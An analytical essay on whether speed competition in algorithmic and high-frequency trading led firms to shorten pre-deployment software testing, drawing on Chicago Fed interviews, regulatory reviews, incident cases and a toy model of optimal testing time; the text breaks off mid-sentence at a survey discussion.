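# Competitive pressure and pre-deployment testing in algorithmic trading, and what the record implies for AI labs

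## How trading software goes live, and what would show that testing was cut

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides on orders or sends them without a person approving each one. High-frequency trading (HFT) is the kind that depends on very fast reactions and holds positions only briefly. From the mid-2000s, trading firms and exchanges competed intensely on speed, and several suffered costly software failures. This competition may have led firms to cut testing. Whether it did is also relevant to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they must choose how long to test a model while their rivals release theirs.

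An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a running list of the offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks) waiting at each price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and can wait in the book, while a market order takes the best price available at once. The exchange's matching engine, a computer, pairs buyers with sellers. Many exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, at equal prices, the earliest. Traders can therefore get ahead of others at the same price by reducing latency, the delay between an event or decision and the order reaching the exchange. The firms competing for this advantage include broker-dealers, registered US firms that trade for customers or themselves and through which others can reach an exchange, and proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money and have no customers.

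US exchanges began quoting shares in pennies instead of fractions of a dollar in 2000, and price data soon arrived faster than human traders could follow. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) cites figures from the research firm TABB Group that put algorithmic trading at 30% of US share volume in 2005 and about 70% in 2009. Exchanges were also competing for orders. Regulation NMS, US rules that took full effect in 2007, prohibits a trading venue from executing a trade at a worse price than another venue offers, and new venues soon entered the market. One of them, BATS, doubled its share of trading in New York-listed stocks by offering a fast platform and rebates for waiting orders, according to the Chicago Fed's *Market Structure, Incentives and Fragility* (2014). Many exchanges also let trading firms place servers beside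 the matching engine, which is called co-location. In futures, the CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), a consultation by the US derivatives regulator, cites one exchange group whose round-trip trade time fell from 127 milliseconds in 2004 to 4.2 in 2011.

### From idea to full size

Suppose a firm wants to trade on imbalance, selling a stock when the waiting asks far outweigh the waiting bids and buying when the reverse holds. The time to market is the time from that idea to its live use. Pre-deployment testing is everything the firm does in between to find faults.

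Programmers first write the code and test it in pieces. A unit test checks one small piece on its own, and a regression test reruns old checks after a change to see whether it broke anything. These tests will catch an imbalance formula with its sign reversed, which would make the program buy when it should sell. They are much worse at catching errors in how the pieces interact. Shen (2021), in *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls*, describes a developer who adds a function that changes a global variable (a value shared across the whole program) that older code already uses as its signal to split or cancel orders. Every function passes its own test, but the program still cancels orders at the wrong moment. A colleague reading the code might notice the conflict. But FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015), which the futures industry's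 trade body compiled from current practice, recommends only that firms have a process for code review "when deemed necessary".

The next step is back-testing, which means running the strategy on past market data to see how it would have behaved. This weeds out ideas that would have lost money even under favorable conditions, since past data doesn't react to the strategy's trades. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a sample order book. The best bid is for 18 shares at $585.33 and the best ask is for 200 shares at $585.94, so the imbalance strategy would sell. A crude back-test fills a sale of 200 shares at the midpoint, about $585.64. In the real book, the sale would use up the bids at four price levels and part of a fifth, fetch about $585.14 a share on average and push the best bid down to $585.01. The back-test therefore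 overstates the sale price by about 50 cents a share, and then replays the next moment of history as if the sale had never happened.

More careful back-tests add an estimate of this market impact, but a simulation can be realistic in other ways and still lack it. In the *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for artificial order books, a plain replay of history passes the first round perfectly, even though orders placed in it have no market impact. Back-tests can also reward luck, because a firm that tries a hundred versions of a strategy and keeps the best is partly selecting the one that happened to suit last year's data. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) mentions a common rule of thumb of halving the back-tested performance to allow for the combined shortfall.

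Simulation puts the program into an artificial market that responds to its orders. Balch and colleagues fill this market with hundreds of simple trading agents. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, who works at Jump Trading, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) use two years of data to estimate how likely each kind of order is, given the current imbalance and the gap between best bid and best ask. They then add a feedback term, so that a large purchase pushes the price up and the price partly falls back afterwards. According to the paper, simulators without such feedback overstate profits and understate risk. A responsive simulation can expose a loop in which the program's own sales set off more sales, which a replay of past data would not show. The firm can also simulate events such as an exchange halting trading in the middle of an order.

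Simulation tests only the situations someone thought to stage, and a trading program has an enormous number of possible paths. In Shen's example, a system that runs smoothly on 5 test stocks may fail on 500 live ones, and the part that fails may be the emergency stop. To catch such faults, the FIA guide recommends load tests, in which testers raise the flow of data and orders until the system breaks. The artificial market also may not resemble the real one, and someone in a hurry could easily mistake a narrow margin of error for a reliable estimate. The LOB-Impact Benchmark finds that impact estimates from fewer than five trading days often have a narrower margin of error than the full sample gives, yet that margin contains the full-sample value only 40–68% of the time.

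Before placing its first real order, the firm runs a script of tests supplied by the exchange, known as conformance testing, to confirm that its system and the exchange's can process each other's messages correctly. It then begins live trading on a small scale. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the European rule on algorithmic trading, which the UK also kept, requires firms to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of venues. Small live trades catch differences between the test environment and the real one, such as a server with the wrong settings, but they miss rare events. If the program mishandles trading halts and none occurs during a two-week pilot, the fault will still be there when the firm starts trading at full size.

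A strategy that earned money trading ten shares at a time may lose it trading ten thousand, because larger orders move the price, and by this point the firm is learning with real money. The firm also keeps changing the program. Some changes affect only the settings, so thoroughly tested code can end up running on settings that nobody tested. In 2007 a Credit Suisse trader who was also a programmer changed an algorithm's parameters, and the program got stuck in a loop and sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes, according to the Chicago Fed's 2010 letter.

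Competition may affect some of these steps more than others. Back-testing tells a firm whether a strategy is likely to make money, so the firm has a financial reason to do it even when it is rushing to beat competitors. Load tests and staged halts mostly guard against events that may never happen.

### Testing, order checks and the kill switch

Accounts of trading failures often confuse safeguards that work at different times. Pre-deployment testing looks for faults before the software runs live. A pre-trade risk control automatically checks each live order before it reaches the market. It might reject an order that exceeds a set number of shares or is priced too far from the last trade. The trading firm, its broker and the exchange can each run one. Such a check can stop a bad order even when nobody knows what caused it. It does not catch a stream of mistaken orders that are each of reasonable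 size, so the FIA guide adds a cap on how many times a strategy may trade and re-enter the market before a person has to switch it back on. The FIA has since consolidated its advice on these controls in a newer paper (FIA, 2024).

The remaining safeguard is monitoring, backed by a kill switch that stops a program's trading at once. FIA treats the switch as a last resort, and a story that the head of the Eurex exchange told at an industry conference suggests why. In 2003, according to the story, an employee at a US trading firm who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm was insolvent in 16 seconds but didn't notice for 47 minutes. The story doesn't imply that the code was faulty, so more testing might not have helped, though a position limit might have.

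A firm can be good at one safeguard and poor at another. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten proprietary trading firms and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them, but simulation testing at some lacked sophistication or covered too few market scenarios. A firm may even do this deliberately, using its live controls to justify less thorough testing.

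### Two kinds of speed

"Speed" in this debate means either low latency or short time to market, and the two create different temptations.

Pre-trade risk controls check each order before it reaches the market, which slows it slightly. High-frequency firms measure time in microseconds (millionths of a second), so they have a reason to remove checks. The CFTC warned that this incentive could produce a "competitive race to the bottom". An industry working group it cites reported that trading firms were negotiating with their clearing brokers over such checks because of the delay. The futures broker MF Global had removed trade limits to speed up trading before a rogue trader cost it $141.5 million in February 2008.

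The incentive that could shorten testing is time to market. A firm that skips a month of simulation gains a month of trading on an idea before rivals find it. Skipping that month doesn't make the firm's orders reach the exchange any faster, so competition over latency gives it no reason to test less.

Both practices appear in the Chicago Fed letter *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), which draws on interviews across the industry. Most of the interviewed trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did so to reduce latency. A few firms said they launched new strategies by tweaking old code and putting it live within minutes. The letter gives no reason for this second practice, and we shouldn't assume that it was also meant to reduce latency.

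There could be an indirect link. A firm that rewrites its software every few months to make it microseconds faster has more changes to test, and may test each one less. But that is a separate hypothesis, and it needs evidence about testing too.

### What the claim says and what would support it

The claim is that competition on speed led trading firms and exchanges to do less pre-deployment testing than they would have done under weaker competition. No one can observe what they would have done, so all the evidence has to be indirect. Testing per change, relative to the change's size and risk, is a better measure than total hours of testing, because a firm that makes more changes can spend more hours testing overall while testing each change less. However, data on testing per change is harder to get.

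Four kinds of finding would support the claim:

- Testing fell over time as competition grew. Showing this would take records from the same firms before and after the mid-2000s. A fall in hours would not be enough, since a firm that automates its tests can spend less time and check more.
- At a given date, firms tested less where competition was fiercer. The comparison would have to allow for the size of the firm, because a small firm may test less for want of staff.
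- Internal emails, minutes or testimony show managers cutting a test short and giving a rival as the reason. This is strong evidence about one firm and weak evidence about the industry.
- Testing changed after a new rule altered the incentive, and changed more at the firms that the rule affected. The regulator picks the date, which removes many rival explanations. But the rule has to change the reward for launching early. A rule about checks in the order path bears on latency.

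If testing held steady or increased during the years of most intense competition, that would be evidence against the claim that competition reduced testing. It would not disprove the claim, because testing might have increased more in a less competitive market.

The list deliberately omits failures, because a count of failures alone cannot show whether testing got worse. The number of failures in a year is roughly the product of four quantities: the number of changes that firms put live, the share of those changes with a serious fault, the share of those faults that testing misses, and the share of the missed faults that live controls fail to stop. With invented figures of 1,000 changes, 10%, 5% and 20%, there is one failure a year. The number rises to four if firms make 4,000 changes and test each as well as before, if they remove pre-trade checks so that live controls miss 80% of faults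 instead of 20%, or if testing deteriorates and misses 20% of faults instead of 5%.

A single disaster also cannot show that competition led firms to cut testing, even one as large as Knight Capital's loss of about $440 million in August 2012. An investigation may establish that a firm never ran the test that would have caught the fault, but this does not show that the firm, or others like it, used to run that test, or that a rival had anything to do with the omission. Market-wide episodes such as the flash crash of May 2010 are even weaker evidence, because many firms' programs were trading at once.

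The failures on record are also an unrepresentative sample. According to the Chicago Fed's 2010 letter, many high-frequency firms are privately held, use proprietary technology and have no customers, so many of their errors may never become public.

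## Theory: when competition shortens testing and when it does not

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) presents the best-known economic model of the speed race, which explains why trading firms spend heavily to cut latency by tiny amounts. The model doesn't include software faults, so it doesn't directly explain how long firms test, though it's easy to assume that the same logic applies to testing.

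Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, jumps in Chicago. Funds that track the same index are now worth more, but offers to sell them remain in the order book at the old price. The firms that posted those offers (market makers) rush to cancel them, while other fast firms rush to buy before the cancellations arrive, which traders call sniping. Firms can profit this way from news that everyone has seen because the exchange processes messages one at a time. If five equally fast firms take part, one trying to cancel and four trying to buy, the cancellation arrives first only one time in five. Market makers expect these losses and widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover them, so investors pay for the losses.

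Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves all of them worse off. In an invented example, two firms each earn $5 million a year while both are slow, and a faster data line costs $3 million a year. If only one firm buys the line, it takes all $10 million and keeps $7 million, while its rival gets nothing. If both buy it, they split the same $10 million and keep $2 million each. Each firm does better by buying whatever its rival does, so both buy, and each ends up $3 million a year poorer than if neither had.

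Not every model of speed has this result. In *Trading Speed Competition*, market makers and the traders who take their offers each gain more from speed when the other side is faster. If each gain in speed is worth as much as the last, firms mostly spend too little on technology. An arms race becomes much more likely when the benefit of extra speed shrinks as trading gets faster.

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, for example one every tenth of a second, in which arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage. Aldridge objects that prices would then react to news more slowly, and cites a study of Taiwan's switch from such auctions to continuous trading in 2020, after which small and mid-sized stocks became easier to trade. The auctions would have one clear benefit for software safety, which is that a firm could spend a few microseconds on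 a pre-trade risk control with almost no competitive disadvantage. But a firm with a new idea would still want to launch it before its rivals, so the pressure to shorten testing could remain.

### How large the race is

Ordinary market data shows who won a race but not who lost, because failed orders do not appear in the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for nine weeks in 2015, which the FCA obtained using its legal powers. These records contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to firms that were too late. Under the paper's basic definition, a race occurs when at least two participants try to trade on or cancel quotes at the same stale price at nearly the same moment, and some succeed while others fail.

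The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these stocks, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races were unprofitable one second later.

Those small sums add up to about £42 per £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without such races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. They put the total at stake at about £60 million a year in UK shares and $5 billion worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange, and better data is still scarce. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of futures trading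 in Chicago, relies on the London figures to interpret orders that arrive within microseconds of each other, because Chicago's public data feed omits failed attempts.

Neither the model nor the London study measures testing. The London records show when an order reached the exchange, but not how long anyone had tested the program that sent it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what delay costs. The £60 million a year is about £240,000 per trading day, and the top three firms won 55% of races, or about 18% each. If every race is worth the same, a firm of that size would give up almost £900,000 in UK shares by missing all the races during an extra month of testing. It would lose more if it also used the program in other markets. This is an upper estimate, since a firm can often keep its old program running while it tests the new one. Still, a firm that has fallen behind on latency loses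 money every day that its faster version stays in testing, so the speed race can create some pressure to test less.

### A toy model of when to launch

A trading firm that bears the losses from its own software failures, as Knight Capital did in 2012, has a selfish reason to test. The prisoner's dilemma in which every firm buys the faster line therefore does not show that every firm must skip tests. The line has a known price, while untested software can cost a firm far more than it hoped to earn.

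The following toy model weighs that reason against the cost of delay. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A firm tests a new strategy for t days and then launches it at full size. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the strategy's value if the firm launches it at once.
- λ is the rate at which that value decays as rivals catch up.
- p is the initial chance that the program contains a serious fault.
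- L is the loss if the fault reaches the market.
- k is the rate at which testing finds faults.

The firm chooses t to maximise

V·exp(−λt) − p·L·exp(−kt)

The first term is the value left after the delay and the second is the expected loss from a fault that testing missed. One more day of testing costs the firm λV·exp(−λt) in lost value and saves it kpL·exp(−kt) in expected losses. The firm should keep testing until the two are equal. When k is greater than λ, that happens at

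t = ln(kpL/λV)/(k − λ)

If kpL is smaller than λV, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and the firm should launch immediately.

Let p be 0.2 and k be 0.1, so that each day of testing removes roughly a tenth of the remaining fault risk. The best testing time then depends on the other three numbers:

| Case | λ per day | V | L | Best testing time | Chance a serious fault remains |
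|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rivals | 0.02 | $10m | $50m | 20.1 days | 2.7% |
| Faster rivals | 0.05 | $10m | $50m | 13.9 days | 5.0% |
| Faster rivals, value halved | 0.05 | $5m | $50m | 27.7 days | 1.3% |
| Faster rivals, value down to $4m | 0.05 | $4m | $50m | 32.2 days | 0.8% |
| Faster rivals, harm to others counted | 0.05 | $10m | $100m | 27.7 days | 1.3% |

When rivals catch up faster and nothing else changes, the firm cuts testing by about six days and the chance of launching with a serious fault nearly doubles. This is what people mean when they say competition makes firms careless. But competition usually also reduces what a strategy can earn. If it halves V, the firm tests for longer than it did when its rivals were slow, because it has less to gain from launching early and just as much to lose from a fault. With these numbers, a fall in V of about 27%, to $7.3 million, would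 cancel the effect of the faster rivals.

The effect of competition on testing depends largely on whether the first firm to launch keeps its advantage. If it does, a firm that is still testing faces a daily chance λ that a rival will launch first and take the whole prize. Faster rivals raise λ without changing V, so firms test for less time.

Suppose instead that the strategy earns a daily profit that shrinks as rivals copy it, regardless of who launched first. In the slow-rivals case, the $10 million is what a strategy earns over its life if it starts at $200,000 a day and loses about 2% of that daily profit each day. If the daily decay is 5% instead, the lifetime value is only $4 million, and the best testing time rises to 32.2 days. Faster decay favors longer testing here because a day's delay costs the firm only that day's profit, and after two or three weeks of faster decay there is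 less profit to lose.

Real trading strategies probably involve both winner-takes-all and eroding profits. A single race over a stale price is winner-takes-all, but another follows a minute later, and a firm that launches a month late can still compete in the races after that. This repeated opportunity looks more like an eroding profit. However, six firms won most of the London races, which could mean that early leaders are hard to displace. Nine weeks of data can't show whether those firms led because they started early.

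The last row of the table adds $50 million of harm to others, such as investors who trade at false prices while the program malfunctions. Counting that harm doubles L and raises the best overall testing time to 27.7 days. The firm has no private reason to wait that long, so it stops at 13.9 days, when it expects to make $2.5 million after its own losses and everyone else expects to lose $2.5 million. Private and social incentives differ even when rivals are slow, since the firm would then test for 20.1 days when 28.8 would be best overall.

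Even that calculation favors the firm, because it counts all of V as a benefit to society, while sniping profits are other traders' losses. If half of V were money taken from others, the best testing time with fast rivals would be 41.6 days.

Better tools can also shorten testing. Suppose they double k to 0.2. With fast rivals, V at $10 million and L at $50 million, the firm tests for 9.2 days instead of 13.9, but the chance that a serious fault remains falls from 5% to about 3%.

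### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the firm pays all of L. In practice, limited liability means that a company's owners can't lose more than they have put in. Suppose the firm has $20 million of capital, so its loss stops there and its brokers or trading partners bear the rest. It would test for 8.7 days if its rivals were slow and not at all if they were fast. A thinly capitalized firm can therefore respond to competition much more sharply than a rich one, and its failures are more likely to hurt others.

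Traders' pay can have the same effect inside a firm. A trader who gets a share of the profits and repays nothing after a loss has a financial incentive to launch on the first day. The risk of being fired discourages this, and a separate testing team with the power to refuse a launch can prevent it. Pay in the industry is high. In an earlier version of the London study, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020) cite a filing in which the trading firm Virtu reports average compensation costs of about $445,000 per employee. But this average doesn't show how much of the pay depended on profits, or whether the people who earned it could overrule the testers.

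Overconfidence can also shorten testing. If programmers think the chance of a serious fault is 10% when it is really 20%, the firm with fast rivals will skip testing, although 13.9 days of testing would be in its own interest. Competition could make overconfidence worse if the firms most confident in their code launch first and others take their success as proof that long tests are unnecessary. It could also correct the mistake, since firms that launch faulty programs lose money and may close.

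Concern for reputation gives some firms a reason to test longer. A broker-dealer whose program misfires may lose customers as well as money on the trades. If those customers were worth another $50 million, the firm would choose to test for 27.7 days, which is also the best length when harm to others is counted. Proprietary trading firms have no customers to lose. They depend on clearing brokers and exchanges, which could cut them off, but a failure that never becomes public may do little harm to their reputation.

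The model also has no stage between testing and full-size trading. A firm that starts with small live orders earns something while it looks for faults, so delay costs it less than the formula implies. And the model counts delay as the only cost of testing, although firms also pay for testers and test systems.

### What falling profits suggest

In the model, shrinking prizes lengthen testing and faster rivals can shorten it, so the industry's profits might help show which effect was stronger. TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading revenue peaked at $7.2 billion in 2009 and fell to $1.8 billion in 2012, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *High-Frequency Trading Profits Crushed … but Danger Remains Unchecked* (2013). Business Insider's *The fastest traders on Wall Street are in trouble* reported later TABB figures that put revenue from share trading at $1.1 billion in 2016. Profits appear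 to have fallen just as steeply. Vahey and Oppenheimer's *The Need For Speed* cites a Rosenblatt Securities estimate that they dropped from $5 billion in 2009 to $1 billion in 2012.

In the toy model, a 27% fall in V, the value of one strategy, cancels the effect of faster rivals. Industry revenue fell by 75%, which, taken at face value, suggests that firms had good reason to test for longer after 2009. However, the number of strategies also changed, so the value of each one may not have fallen by the same percentage.

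It is also doubtful that competition caused most of the fall. 24/7 Wall St. linked it to volatility, the size of price swings, which had dropped sharply since the 2008 financial crisis. Business Insider blamed low volatility and rising costs. More recent results fit the same explanation. Davies (2026), in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, reports that Hudson River Trading's revenue rose 74% in the first nine months of 2026 and that Citadel Securities had already matched its record revenue for the whole of 2025, and credits "the right kind of volatility". If calm markets caused most of the earlier fall, that fall is weak evidence about competition. Calm markets may not even have encouraged longer testing, because a runaway program also tends to lose less when prices barely move. If L falls in proportion to V, the best testing time stays the same.

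Brogaard, Garriott and Pomeranets (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, separated competition from volatility more carefully. They identified 240 occasions between 2009 and 2012 when a high-frequency firm began trading a particular stock on Alpha, a Canadian trading venue. They compared each stock over 20 days with similar stocks that no such firm had just entered, so a market-wide calm would affect both groups. Established high-frequency firms lost an average of 2.9 percentage points of trading volume to each newcomer. Their revenue per dollar traded also fell, but the estimate was too noisy to distinguish from zero. The loss of volume suggests that being first into a stock doesn't protect a firm for long, which favors the eroding-profit version of the model. This evidence is modest because entering a stock is different from inventing a strategy.

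In the same study, some newcomers traded lightly for about a week before increasing their volume, "perhaps to test whether their strategies behave as expected". Brogaard and colleagues used the jump in volume to date each firm's real entry. The same data could show whether firms entering more crowded stocks had shorter trial periods, which would be much more direct evidence than industry revenue on whether competition shortens testing.

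Falling profits could even have reduced testing. A firm that has lost most of its revenue may cut its testing staff, and a firm close to insolvency has little to lose if a launch goes wrong. Business Insider described closures and mergers across the industry, so some firms may well have been in one of these positions.

Theory alone therefore does not settle whether competition shortened testing. It more likely did so before the 2009 peak, because potential profits were still large while the number of fast rivals was growing. After 2009, competition most plausibly shortened testing at thinly capitalized firms, especially where the first to launch could expect to keep most of the profit. The model gives little reason to expect shorter tests at a well-capitalized firm whose strategies rivals would soon copy anyway.

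## What firms and exchanges told interviewers and surveys

In the interviews behind their October 2012 letter on high-speed trading, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago came close to asking firms directly whether they cut testing to keep up with rivals. They held more than thirty interviews, mainly with US organizations, and wrote a separate paper on each type of organization. The paper on proprietary trading firms covers nine firms in three cities. The staff also interviewed five exchanges, five brokers, several software vendors, and the clearing houses (which stand behind trades until they settle) covered in *How Do Clearing Organizations Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012).

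The interviewers asked each organization which of the controls already recommended by regulators and industry groups it had. They therefore learned much more about order checks and kill switches than about testing. They also asked some open questions, such as what kept people awake at night, so anyone worried about rushed software could have mentioned it. The papers name none of the organizations, so outsiders can't compare a firm's answers with its record.

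The Chicago Fed had finished the interviews for its study by October 2011, when the first paper came out. Knight Capital's loss in August 2012 therefore didn't prompt the study, although IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms 'more common than anticipated,' says Chicago Fed study* (2012) reported that it did. A firm that told an official in 2011 that it put code live within minutes may have thought it was describing an ordinary habit, but after Knight's collapse the same admission would have sounded reckless.

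### From minutes to a year

The nine trading firms took anywhere from minutes to a year to develop, test and deploy a strategy. Most had formal processes for this work. The few that deployed within minutes did so by altering old code.

This range combines three stages, so it doesn't measure testing time alone. A firm that takes a year might spend eleven months on research and programming. If a firm takes only minutes, it isn't running a long simulation, although automated tests of a small change can finish that quickly.

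The amount of checking a change needs also depends on its size. A few minutes may be enough if a programmer lowers an order size from 500 shares to 400, but at least two of the quick changes that interviewees described needed more. The Chicago Fed's October 2012 letter describes a firm that lost control of a program and responded by adding pre-trade checks. Someone then introduced a new bug while fixing the code that had caused the problem, and the firm lost control of a program again. People repairing a failure probably hurry whether or not they have rivals.

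*How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2012) reports the other case, which a broker described. In late 2010, one of the broker's customers changed some old code and began trading with it, and an error in the new version lost the customer a substantial sum in two minutes. The customer's own risk system caught the problem, but only after the customer had traded 104% of its daily margin, the collateral behind its positions.

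### A reason for missing checks, none for quick launches

The firms that applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies said latency was the reason. This is fairly good evidence that competition over latency weakened live controls at these firms, because they had little to gain by giving that reason to a central bank.

The evidence on quick launches is much weaker, because the study records the practice but not the reason for it. The firms may have been racing rivals to a new idea, responding to a change in the market, or treating the edit as trivial, or they may have had nobody available to test it. Weaker competition would have led to longer tests if the firms were racing rivals, but it might have made no difference in the other cases.

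The study also has no earlier baseline. A firm that launched code within minutes in 2011 may have worked that way since it opened.

Some press coverage missed this distinction. Finextra's *Chicago Fed calls for tighter control of high speed traders* said many firms were skirting the rules "in the interests of speed-to-market". The firms had instead cited latency as their reason for skipping order checks, and many of the "rules" were voluntary recommendations.

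The Futures Industry Association's group for proprietary trading firms welcomed the letter and did not dispute the findings (FIA PTG 2012). It urged firms to review their procedures for developing software and for approving, recording and installing changes to live software. The group had reason to object if its members thought the description was wrong, so the lack of objection mildly supports the study. It did not explain why some firms launched so quickly.

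### How often programs ran out of control

According to the October 2012 letter, two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms had experienced at least one errant algorithm. In the underlying paper, this figure is six of nine firms, and it includes firms affected by another firm's runaway program as well as firms that had one themselves. A firm affected by another's program may have tested its own software well. The sample is also very small, and the researchers did not pick it at random. Even if they had, six of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

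The letter adds that runaway programs were "more common than anticipated", the phrase IR Impact used in its headline. The phrase compares the findings with the researchers' expectations and doesn't mean that such failures were becoming more common.

The exchanges might seem better placed to count failures, since every order passes through them. Clark and Ranjan (2011), in *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, asked all five how often programs ran out of control, and got five very different answers:

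| Exchange | How often programs ran out of control | What else staff said |
|---|---|---|
| A | Extremely rarely | They had never had to shut down a trading firm's server |
| B | Not since 2008, when a program traded with itself 10,000 times | They saw one or two erroneous trades a day |
| C | A few times a year | They could detect a runaway program only if it moved prices significantly |
| D | Daily in rarely traded options, counting clearly erroneous trades too | Detection time depended on the pattern and the market impact |
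| E | Unable to say | |

The interviewers found no standard definition of an out-of-control algorithm, so much of the variation in reported incidents may come from what each exchange counted. Exchange D counted clearly erroneous trades together with runaway programs. Exchange B reported no incidents for about three years, but it would have reported them daily if it had counted the same way.

Exchange C also could not easily identify programs that slowly built up unwanted positions, though its staff had heard of them. A trading firm that lost money this way would know, but the exchange might see only normal trading. These answers therefore can't establish how many failures there were, let alone whether inadequate testing caused them.

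The brokers gave fewer numbers but better descriptions. Two of the four whose customers sent orders directly to exchanges had seen those customers lose control of programs. Between them they described five cases, including the altered code of late 2010. These were the other four:

- In 2009 an exchange stopped acknowledging orders for almost two minutes, and a customer's program sent it 999,000 orders in that time.
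- A customer forgot to reset a message counter at the end of the day, as one exchange required. The next day it traded 30 million shares, lost $500,000 and ended up closing its equities desk.
- A firm's trading system crashed and stopped communicating properly with its risk system. It kept sending orders and bought $50 million of securities at the market close.
- In October 2008 a trading firm was selling itself to another, and the buyer asked it to switch off its risk system near the close as part of a test. The risk system had been blocking a fault in the trading software that nobody had noticed. The firm bought $17–18 million of securities in the 20 seconds before the close and the 20 seconds after it.

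Only the late-2010 case clearly followed a rushed code change. Better testing might still have helped in others. For example, a firm can simulate an exchange that stops replying and check whether its program keeps sending orders. The forgotten counter looks more like a failure of daily procedure.

The October 2008 case shows a risk of relying on live controls instead of tests. The risk system worked so well that it hid the fault, and the firm discovered it only when the protection was off. The firm then couldn't provide enough collateral for the trades, so its broker had to take them over. Theory predicts this problem for thinly capitalized firms. Some interviewees had similar worries. One broker said newcomers to high-speed trading might lack a background in risk management, and a vendor was concerned about poor controls at some smaller firms entering the market.

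### Competing for customers with looser checks

One broker told Clark and Ranjan that it had lost customers to brokers that applied fewer pre-trade checks or allowed unfiltered access, which means sending orders to an exchange under a broker's identity without passing the broker's pre-trade risk controls. This happened before the US securities regulator, the SEC, announced a rule against unfiltered access. After the announcement, one broker gained customers who had previously had unfiltered access elsewhere, while two others said the rule had made no difference to their business.

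One vendor made a similar claim to Clark, Ranjan and colleagues (2011) in *What Tools Do Vendors Provide to Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, saying that some clearing firms had let customers run their own checks "in the race to get more business". Another vendor doubted that anyone traded with no limits at all. The paper on exchanges repeated the claim a month later, adding the word "may" but leaving out the second vendor's doubt. The claim comes from one person, though a reader who sees it in both papers could easily take it for two findings. The broker's account of lost customers is better evidence because it is first-hand, but a broker that loses customers also has a reason to blame its rivals' low standards.

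One broker loosened a check for a commercial reason other than latency. Some exchanges share out trades among the orders waiting at the best price in proportion to their size, so a larger order gets a larger share even if it arrives later. The broker gave its customers higher order-size limits in these markets to improve their chances of trading, although higher limits catch fewer mistakes.

Checks at the exchange avoid part of this problem because they delay every firm's orders equally, so no firm gains an advantage by skipping them. All five exchanges limited the size of orders and the number of messages a firm could send in a given period. But staff at one exchange said that when it let market makers set further limits for themselves, most set them too high to give any protection. Staff at another exchange knew of trading firms that had no pre-trade checks of their own and relied on the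 exchange's.

The same solution is harder to apply to testing. An exchange can require every firm to pass a conformance test, but this reveals little about whether a strategy is safe. Apparently not all trading venues required one, since brokers suggested that they all should. Most of the brokers had no formal procedure for auditing customers that traded directly. Some checked that the customer's connections worked and that it had risk limits in place, in some cases by asking for screenshots. None of the periodic checks they described covered how the customer tested its code, so a firm was unlikely to lose its broker for cutting its testing.

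### What interviewees said about competition

Three of the five exchanges named competition as their top worry, but their comments give little support to the claim that it reduced testing. One exchange wondered whether rivals were using predatory pricing to drive others out of business. Staff at an exchange outside the US complained of a "race to the bottom in risk management" among European clearing houses, which they said was making systems less stable. This complaint does connect competition with the quality of technology, but it concerns clearing houses, and the paper gives no example of a test that anyone shortened or skipped.

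The brokers did complain that the SEC's deadline for its new rule might have left some firms too little time to get their risk systems right. A legal deadline can cut testing short just as a rival's launch can, and it applies to every firm at once.

Several interviewees thought that competition was changing. Some brokers said that speed had become a commodity and that many customers were rethinking their strategies to focus less on it. A vendor expected future profits to depend on new and better strategies. If they were right, firms were starting to compete less on latency and more on how quickly they could bring new strategies to market, which could directly shorten testing. But exchange staff described shrinking profits and job cuts at trading firms, which could have either lengthened or shortened testing, and the interviews don't show which effect was stronger.

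Competition could also make each day of testing less effective. *HFTs Adjust to New Realities* (Flanagan, 2012) quotes Louis Lovas of OneMarketData, which sells software for managing market data, as saying that competition was making algorithms more complex at an accelerating rate. If a program becomes twice as complex and the firm still tests it for two weeks, the tests will probably catch a smaller share of its faults. The argument is plausible, but Lovas gave no figures, and his company stood to benefit if trading firms thought they needed better data for their tests.

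### The industry's own surveys

In its 2013 consultation, the CFTC asked whether it should write new rules for automated trading. FIA (2013) replied with a letter that included the results of two surveys of its members, one of proprietary trading firms and one of futures brokers.

Twenty-six trading firms responded. FIA's two groups for such firms, one of them European, had more than 30 members between them at the time, so the survey probably reached a large part of the membership. It says less about trading firms that had not joined. The answers suggest that these controls were very common:

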